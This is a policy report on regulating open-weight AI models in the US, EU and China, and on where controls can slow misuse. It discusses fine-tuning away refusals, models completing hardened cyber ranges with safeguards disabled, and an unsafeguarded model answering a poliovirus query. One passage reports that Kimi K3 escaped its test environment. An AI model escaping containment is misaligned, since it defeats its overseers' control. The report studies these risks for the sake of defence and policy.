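The duty to report incidents works less well for open models. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own records, but the developer of an open model depends on users, victims or researchers to report it. The plan must also describe how the company protects its unreleased weights, but that protection no longer matters for a model once the company has published its weights.

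New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the California law. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also requires developers to report incidents.

These laws probably don't cover today's leading open-weight models. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as much. A law that uses training compute to measure danger therefore exempts developers who get good results with less of it, including those who save compute by distilling another company's model.

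### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Uploading weights to a public site counts as offering the model, so the law can apply to Moonshot AI even if the company has no European office.

Developers of open-source models are partially exempt. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. The exemption encourages developers to disclose part of the recipe.

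Some open-weight models do not qualify as open source. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open source if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires large companies to negotiate with Moonshot if they sell access to language models. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such condition.

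The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers gave open-source developers lighter duties because publishing a model already tells users much of what the documentation would. But knowing a model's architecture does not protect anyone from its ability to write exploits, so this reason does not apply to dangerous capabilities.

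Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train Kimi K3, but the training compute can be roughly estimated by counting six operations per active parameter for each token. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would pass the EU threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and California's at about 160 trillion. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 30 trillion. If Kimi K3 used the same amount, its training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. Kimi K3 would then face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but remain far below California's threshold.

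The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these duties prohibits publishing the weights or a training paper.

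Several of the duties assume that the developer still controls the model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model can comply only by taking down its own copy. Reducing the risk of an open model therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before releasing the weights.

No one else takes over these duties when a user strips out the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

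The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, has a provision much like the second exemption in the abandoned US rule. It exempts a company from the code's security commitments for any closed model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. Each stronger open release therefore reduces the number of closed models whose weights the code protects, and very few would still be covered if open models reached the frontier.

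### What China proposes to control

China's existing AI rules apply mainly to services. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Meanwhile, developers published their weights for users everywhere. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both open-source development and secure, controllable AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. Webster thought the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese targets was more likely to bring restrictions than fear of dissidents using open models.

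On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The additions include 23 AI technologies. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17.

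One of the bans covers AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licensing rules apply to AI tools that find software vulnerabilities and exceed specified benchmarks, and to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

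A separate licensing rule covers the core technology of leading models, including weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for improving training or making the model run faster. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to sell its training method privately to a foreign company, even if it never handed over the finished model.

The ministry says the measures are for safety, and that terrorists or other hostile groups could misuse some of the technologies. ChinaTalk interprets the entries on cyberattacks and sensitive data as protecting state security, but the one on leading models as protecting intellectual property. The promise of automatic licences for publishing the most capable models supports this interpretation, because a government that mainly feared the spread of general AI capabilities would be unlikely to offer them.

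### How the three tests for leading models combine

A model falls under the rule on core technology if it meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities or other measures.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, instead describes the size and ranking tests as applying only to models trained on important data. Kimi K3 would then need a licence only if Moonshot had used such data. The law firms Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026) treat important data as a separate ground for control. On their reading, which ChinaTalk shares, Kimi K3 would need a licence based on its 2.8 trillion parameters alone.

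The compute test covers no Chinese model so far. The size test covers four, according to ChinaTalk: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had not yet passed two trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just below the limit.

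The ranking test is broader and harder to predict. The draft names no official ranking but counts results from major testing organisations and large industry platforms. Possible measures include overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety and training efficiency. GLM-5.3 is below the size limit, but it could qualify through its cyber skills if an accepted ranking put it in the top ten. A cheap model of modest ability could qualify through heavy use alone.

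The timing of a release may also matter, since Akin says the ranking applies at the moment of export. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for more than a week before it published the weights, which gave testers time to rank the model. A model whose weights were published on the first day would have no public ranking yet, though it could still meet one of the other two tests. The draft may therefore slightly favor developers who publish weights without first giving outsiders time to discover a problem.

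A model is exempt from the rule on important data if that data was lawfully available to the public. It is also exempt if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and did not substantially improve the model's usefulness for core research in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. An exempt model is still subject to the three tests for leading models.

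### What a Chinese developer could still publish

The Chinese draft does not apply to AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so nobody would need a licence to send someone a copy of Kimi K3's weights or DeepSeek's R1 paper. US export law has a similar exclusion for published material. But while publishing a file generally removes it from control under US rules, the Chinese draft treats the first open-source release of a controlled model as an export, so the developer would have to apply for a licence before uploading it.

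The application is unlikely to be refused. The ministry told reporters that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and that export could basically go ahead as soon as the developer had filed (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is unsure what this will mean in practice. At the least, the government would learn about a release in advance and could try to stop a model that alarmed it.

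Automatic licences are available only for the 17 restricted technologies, so a developer could not publish a model at all if it fell under one of the six bans. This matters most for hacking skills, because it is unclear when a general model that writes good exploits would count as banned malicious-code technology. The draft sets technical thresholds, but a developer would have to work out how they apply to a model that can do many other things.

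Services would face fewer restrictions than weights. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a paid API without an export licence, because the weights would stay in China. Small versions that run on a customer's device would also be exempt. Putting the model on servers abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own overseas cloud. Colville says the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. A cloud company could still download the weights after their release, but it might no longer receive them early to prepare its software.

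### Registration before export

The licensing system is still a proposal, but a temporary duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue applies, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first tell the ministry who will receive it, what it is for, where it is going and how much the deal is worth. Registration records the transaction and doesn't involve requesting permission. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

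The duty applies when the owner of a technology sells it abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The rule would let the government apply export controls to similar purchases, including a foreign company's attempt to acquire a training recipe by buying the firm that owns it. The announcement does not mention employees who take the same knowledge to a new job.

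It also does not state clearly whether an open-source release requires registration. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Akin noted on 20 November that the range of activities a company must register was still unsettled. The ministry leaves exporters to decide whether their technology is on the list.

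DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently chose to register. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that an account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that both had completed the procedure and then proceeded with open-source releases and foreign licences. State media have an interest in showing that the system works smoothly. But Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the duty to register began, so registration evidently did not stop open releases.

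### How developers changed their models

Developers were more cautious about hacking in their November 2026 releases. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Until then, Qwen had been among the most downloaded families of open-weight models.

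Ding and Anderson present these decisions as following the government's proposal. The draft does give developers reasons to act this way. Removing a model's hacking skills lowers the risk that it falls under the ban on malicious-code technology, and keeping the weights private lets a company serve foreign customers without an export licence. However, none of the three companies is quoted as saying it acted because of the draft.

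They had other reasons too. Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for security reviews in August, two months before the announcement. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. In November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber skills, and soon their biology skills, would become good enough to do real harm. Alibaba could also earn more from a flagship model that customers cannot run themselves. The draft may have strengthened a tendency that had already begun.

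Measuring how much ability the developers removed would require independent tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get past the first stage when Hacktron asked it to adapt an exploit, but neither did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the result may have little to do with Moonshot's changes. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers leaving offensive material out of training a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but says no current method can remove all the risk.

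### After the consultation

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Akin's account five days later still described the licensing rules as a proposal, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December. The latter refers to the consultation as still open, so it may have been written before that date. Neither mentions a final catalogue or a date for one.

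The delay gives developers a reason to publish soon. ChinaTalk points out that anything they release before the final rules apply will already be in the public domain and therefore outside the controls. For now, a Chinese developer with a new frontier model may have to register before publishing the weights but does not need the proposed licence.

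## Where can regulation still add friction?

As of December 2026, developers can publish a frontier model almost anywhere, and people who download one can ignore its licence. But someone who wants to misuse a model still has to find a copy, run it on suitable hardware and act on its output, for example by breaking into a network or buying biological material. Governments can regulate the companies that control many of these steps.

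Export controls can still help, in Khawam's view, but "only at the right chokepoints". He begins with the June order that barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All users had to go through Anthropic, so the order took effect at once, but the company could not tell foreigners from Americans and had to shut out everyone. The episode suggests that a chokepoint must be hard to avoid, and that whoever controls it must be able to identify the people it should stop. After publication, no single step meets both conditions for every kind of user.

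*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) divides potential attackers into less-skilled individuals, criminal groups and states. The division is also useful for other harms. A casual user has an ordinary computer, little technical knowledge and limited patience. A criminal group can spend thousands of dollars, follow technical instructions and use false identities. A state has data centres, specialists and spies. Nobody has measured the effect of every control on all three, so the entries in the table are judgements.

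| Point of intervention | Casual user | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and staged access before release | Must wait | Must wait or use an older model | Must wait, unless it steals the weights or has its own model |
| Removal by hosts | May give up or ask someone with more skill | Finds another copy | Probably has a copy already |
| Rules for companies that run models | Loses the easiest access to large models | Rents hardware and runs its own copy | Hardly affected |
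| Identity checks by cloud providers | Rarely rents servers | Needs a false identity or a careless provider | Uses its own data centres, though its companies may train more slowly |
| Limits on business use | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
| DNA synthesis screening | Probably stopped | Must evade the checks | Can make its own DNA |

### Testing and staged access

Before release, only the developer has authorised copies of the weights, so delaying release delays access for everyone who has not stolen them or built an equally capable model. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

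MacCarthy adds that such tests would be ineffective unless the government could ban a model that failed. He describes an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. A government would have to find that out before banning a model, because an unsafeguarded model that gives useless instructions is much less dangerous than one that gives good ones.

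De Gregorio would restrict specific skills instead of whole models. A developer could publish the main weights but require a licence or identity check for components that make the model good at cyberattacks. He admits this is technically difficult. One possible method is the removable modules that AE Studio and Anthropic tested, but the tests have not yet shown that these modules can separate hacking from ordinary programming.

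A simpler form of staged access is to let trusted testers use the model first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but a criminal group could use the weights as soon as the two-week hold ended. Staged access only delays misuse unless the developer is willing to cancel or change the release when testers find a serious danger.

### If one country does not take part

A single developer in a country without mandatory testing can make a dangerous model available to everyone. Amodei accepts this and says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. But a partial agreement could still cause some delay, depending on how far the best developer outside the agreement trails those inside it.

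On 1 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 91 days behind the closed frontier on the index Raschka uses, while Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. If the United States alone had blocked Ergo, users would have lost no general capability, because a stronger Chinese model was already public. If China alone had blocked its developers' new releases that autumn, Ergo would probably have been the best open model, and the open frontier would have been roughly twelve weeks further back. The gap could be different for a dangerous skill such as writing exploits.

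China's participation therefore matters most, and its government is building some of the systems that a testing agreement would need, though for its own purposes. Thorbecke's opinion piece *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the export proposal of October 2026 as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, even though it is not doing so now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the temporary duty to register exports will give officials better data for deciding what to license.

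Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. MacCarthy points out that American and Chinese police already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres. Both arguments are strongest for harms that neither government wants. Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder, because states also use hacking for espionage and would have to agree on which capabilities to give up.

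Even an agreement between the two countries would not cover every capable developer. It would delay open models only until a team elsewhere, such as the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi, caught up, unless that team's government joined too.

### What happened when hosts removed image models

Hosts can refuse an upload or remove a model after a complaint. The best evidence of what this achieves comes from image models used to make sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Many of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image model to depict a particular person or act. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 33,804 of the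 221,304 items surveyed on Civitai (15%) carried a flag for the likeness of a real person.

Civitai's early checks relied on uploaders' honesty. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the site seemed to review a model by hand only if the uploader had tagged it as representing a real person or a minor. Civitai's payment processors applied stronger pressure and made it ban several kinds of sexual content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

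Users had time to save the models before they disappeared, and in a coordinated effort they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some stayed there for nearly five months despite several removal requests, although they broke Hugging Face's rules. If Civitai had about 34,000 models of real people before the ban, roughly 15% reappeared on Hugging Face. This is approximate, because the counts come from different sources and users may have saved other models elsewhere. The ban probably made most of the models harder to find, but the ones people wanted most were the most likely to remain available.

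In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites a year later for image models advertised for uses that major hosts prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About three-quarters were for sexual content. The total also includes models that copy protected characters, and it counts different versions and copies separately. Only 935 were for depicting real people, far fewer than Civitai alone had before its ban. This is consistent with the ban having worked on openly advertised models, but the team searched with terms such as "nudify" and could have missed models listed only under a person's name.

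Many models stayed available through CivArchive, a site that collects links to models from other hosts and publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models were still accessible after their original hosts banned them. On 24 April 2025, one day after Civitai introduced an earlier set of stricter rules, users transferred a large number of models to CivArchive. The number of new models of this kind uploaded to Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

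Regulators could exploit CivArchive's reliance on Hugging Face, which stores many of its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 collections, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had a missing or empty description, so a search for suspicious words would not find them. Hosts could instead share digital fingerprints of banned files and automatically block exact copies. Uploaders could get around this by slightly changing a file, but most casual users would not know how.

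Removing a specialised model also leaves the general model it was built on. In a test of 170 of the specialised models, another AI model rated the harmfulness of their images on a five-point scale. The specialised models averaged 3.42 for the content they were designed to produce, compared with 3.07 for the general models. Much of the ability to make harmful images would therefore remain even if hosts found and removed every specialised model.

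### Casual users who depend on skilled ones

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how people without technical skills get around the removal of models. The study covers 41 days of posts from a section of the message board 4chan where users request fake sexual images. Requesters usually post a photograph and describe what they want, and providers with the necessary models and hardware make the images. The most active provider produced 780 items. Removing a model from a popular site therefore does little to stop requesters if providers know where to find another copy.

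Almost all the sexual models shared on the board came through one archive. Their original hosts had deleted 63% of those models at least once, but people could still download them. This shows that the people who supply everyone else can still get the models they need. It does not mean that 63% of removals fail, because the archive exists to preserve deleted models and the researchers counted only working links.

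Removals may also move activity to other sites. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that tool sharing on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban, and treats this as a possible sign of displacement. One user wrote that a respected maker of models shared them only through BitTorrent "because he is American". This anonymous comment is weak evidence that the threat of legal trouble can make even a skilled person's work harder for beginners to find.

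Large language models should be harder to preserve than image models. Most LoRAs are small, and the popular image model SDXL needs only eight gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. Few volunteers could store or run Kimi K3. But a criminal group would need to find only one remaining copy, perhaps on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site outside the reach of American courts. A state could have downloaded the model on the day it was released.

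Hosts could also require identification before a download. Just Security warns that such checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse by people in the same country. One member of a group could pass the check and copy the file for the rest.

### Companies that run models for customers

Most people who use a very large open model send their requests to a company that runs it. That company can filter dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Such services handle a lot of traffic. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many different models. The figure covers only one company's traffic, so it does not show what share of all users rely on such services.

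Rules for these companies would mainly affect casual users, who cannot easily replace a service with their own servers. A criminal group could afford to rent processors and run a model such as Kimi K3 without filters. De Gregorio notes that in early 2025 sellers on darknet forums were already offering Xanthorox AI, a system made for cyberattacks and designed to run on private hardware. So criminals who lack the skill to run a model can buy access from other criminals.

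When some companies will run a model that others refuse, a rule has to cover the whole market to make much difference. OctoML, which generated images for Civitai's users, stopped working with the site after journalists reported that people were using it to make images that could count as child pornography, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai continued without OctoML. By 2026, two companies were offering paid access to 3,930 of the models in Wang and colleagues' study.

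Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single control and recommends several layers, including control over access to running models. Layers help most when each takes a different kind of effort to get around. Someone who finds a copy of a deleted model file, for example, may still be unable to run it. Rules on services, however, don't affect a group that runs models on its own servers.

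### Identity checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers often do not know what customers do with the processors they rent, but they can find out who the customers are and how much computing power they want. This information is useful for spotting the training of a frontier model, which takes thousands of processors for weeks or months. It is much less useful for spotting misuse of a finished model, because a criminal group renting enough processors to run one looks like any small business.

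Until recently, US rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called renting a "path of least resistance" for customers who could not buy the chips. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that path. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule places duties on both hardware sellers and data centre operators, including operators outside the United States. The rule had not taken effect when WilmerHale described it three days later.

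According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule requires chip sellers to know who their customers' customers are. The department also claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although it previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. This claim could deter providers before the new duties begin, but a court might reject it.

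The rule targets companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, so it would slow Chinese developers more than criminals. A state could also reserve its own data centres for its highest-priority projects. To slow criminals, providers would need to check customers everywhere, and the checks would have to withstand deliberate fraud. Anthropic's experience with resellers' fake accounts is discouraging. But renting a cluster for weeks leaves a larger payment trail than opening a chatbot account, and that trail may help the police after a crime the checks failed to prevent.

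### Would a ban on business use help?

In July 2026 some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed the idea because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also said a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this has never been his aim. A ban would also protect his own company, so he was arguing against its short-term commercial interest.

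A ban on businesses using certain models would do little to stop deliberate attacks. The hackers who used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries were already breaking the law, and a ban would not affect states either. It would mainly take cheap models away from companies that obey it.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. Contrary to the common view, he argues that such a ban could be enforced, because attackers need somewhere to download the weights, such as Hugging Face, or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. This would work against many casual users. But the deepfake evidence shows that determined users keep copies and find other hosts, and MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach facilities abroad. Rules for hosts and cloud providers would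 have the same effect as the ban, so his argument does not answer Amodei's objection to restricting ordinary businesses.

Rules for businesses are more useful against accidents. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A company that gives such a model access to its own network could cause damage without any bad actor. A government could require the company to isolate and monitor the model, whether it is open or closed. Amodei's objection does not apply to such a rule, because legitimate businesses are the users it is meant to reach.

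Access to the American market could also give the US government leverage over developers. MacCarthy would make access conditional on meeting US safety rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate. Chinese developers could lose sales if they were shut out, as *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. But the threat of a ban could change a developer's behaviour only if the developer could regain access by meeting the rules, which a ban imposed to punish distillation would not allow.

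### DNA synthesis and other steps outside AI

Some controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can stop someone regardless of whether their instructions came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

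A casual user would probably fail a DNA supplier's screening and would also lack the laboratory skills to use the DNA. A criminal or terrorist group with a trained biologist might pose as a research company, divide an order among several suppliers or look for one that does not screen. It could also buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. A state with its own laboratories would not need an outside supplier. Screening can be effective against a capable group only if nearly all suppliers do it and have a way to notice when someone splits an order between them.

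Physical checks become more important as models make expert knowledge easier to get. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in summer 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. It also warns that export rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk, so more regulation in this area won't necessarily improve safety. Amodei worries that future models could help people turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials. If he is right, screening DNA orders would miss some of the most dangerous projects.

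In cybersecurity, an attacker needs a way into the target's network, and Kimi K3 was given one in the British and American tests where it completed a network attack. Stronger login checks and limits on what each account can reach can therefore block some attacks that a model could otherwise finish. These defenses work best against casual users who rely on simple methods, because a criminal group can steal or buy a password and a state can spend months looking for an opening.

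For sexual deepfakes, the steps outside AI where regulation can add friction are payment and distribution. Cui and colleagues found links to file-sharing services, private groups on Discord and Telegram, and websites that make fake nude images for as little as $0.06 each. Payment companies can cut off the commercial websites, as they threatened to do with Civitai, but they can't stop unpaid providers on 4chan. Closing a community can also move its users elsewhere. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, and MrDeepFakes, a large marketplace, closed in May 2025, yet Cui and colleagues found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on 4chan in early 2026.

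### Which actor matters for which harm

Casual users matter most with sexual deepfakes. In the 4chan study, 56% of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5% in earlier studies of other communities. Many requesters seem to target people they know. If someone gives up because a website has closed or a model is hard to find, there may be one fewer victim, so friction is worthwhile even if experts can avoid it.

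Removing models of particular people helps less than it used to, because newer models such as Wan can turn a single photograph into a video without a separate model of the person. Cui and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan. Rules for the websites and providers that make the images would cover these cases better than a ban on person-specific models.

Criminal groups, the most important actors in financially motivated cyberattacks, can find another host and rent servers, so removing a file after release will not delay them much. A group expecting a large ransom could easily afford the $1,000 or so that each of GLM-5.3's browser exploits cost, and a few hundred dollars more for hosting would not deter it. Testing before release can delay these groups more, and security at the target can make an attack less profitable.

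In biology, a small group with laboratory training is a greater concern than the many people who might ask a model a dangerous question. If 1,000 people tried to misuse a model and friction stopped 990 of them, that would be a major success against image abuse, but one of the remaining ten might still have the skill to make a pandemic weapon. This favours controls on models before release and on the materials needed to make a weapon, because a single measure there can stop a skilled group as well as a beginner.

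Controls on hosts, services and businesses would do little to stop a state that wanted a model for war or surveillance. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will train a more powerful model than any in the United States, perhaps in secret and only for its own armed forces. Since such a model might never be sold or released, only controls on the chips and knowledge needed to build it could slow that government.

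## What can be done with the time that friction buys?

A delay protects people only if someone uses it to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, based a strategy on this idea in her 2025 piece *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced models could help terrorists attack a power grid or make a virus, but argues that governments should not try to block the spread of such models indefinitely. Those attacks require a fixed level of ability, and the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling, so a permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller computers and ever more people. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to make every large landowner a suspect.

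She suggests treating the gap between the most capable models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Policymakers can lengthen it by delaying the release of a particular capability or by forecasting it earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. AISI applied a narrower version of the idea to its July 2026 measurements, describing the lag of four to seven months in cyber skills as time to prepare for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

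The argument assumes that defenders get enough warning, can use the new capability before attackers do, and can put their defences in place before it spreads.

### How much warning defenders get

The clearest warning that open-weight models may soon gain a dangerous ability is a closed model that already has it. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack. In late July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which could occasionally complete it too. Defenders had a little over three months between the warning and the release of a downloadable model with some of the same ability.

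AISI's next warning surprised the institute itself. It had built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Open-weight models also take about five months to catch up in cyber skills, so testers who start building a harder test only after models pass the old one may finish it too late to give much warning.

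The result also doesn't show which real networks are at risk. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limitations: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, and AISI thinks a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

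Toner mentions the danger that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on an already public base model, is a mild example. No test of closed models would reveal this danger.

### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It promised $100 million in usage credits. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

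The partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws (of high or critical severity), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These examples support the premise about access, especially because Mozilla's fixes protect every Firefox user who installs the update.

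Outsiders could check little of this, because software companies usually keep the details of a flaw secret for up to 90 days while they repair it. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models that were already on sale, and restricting Mythos gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic suggests. But building a working attack is a different skill from finding a flaw, and Anthropic claims that Mythos has a larger lead in building attacks.

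### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

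The backlog then grew. In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's public record:

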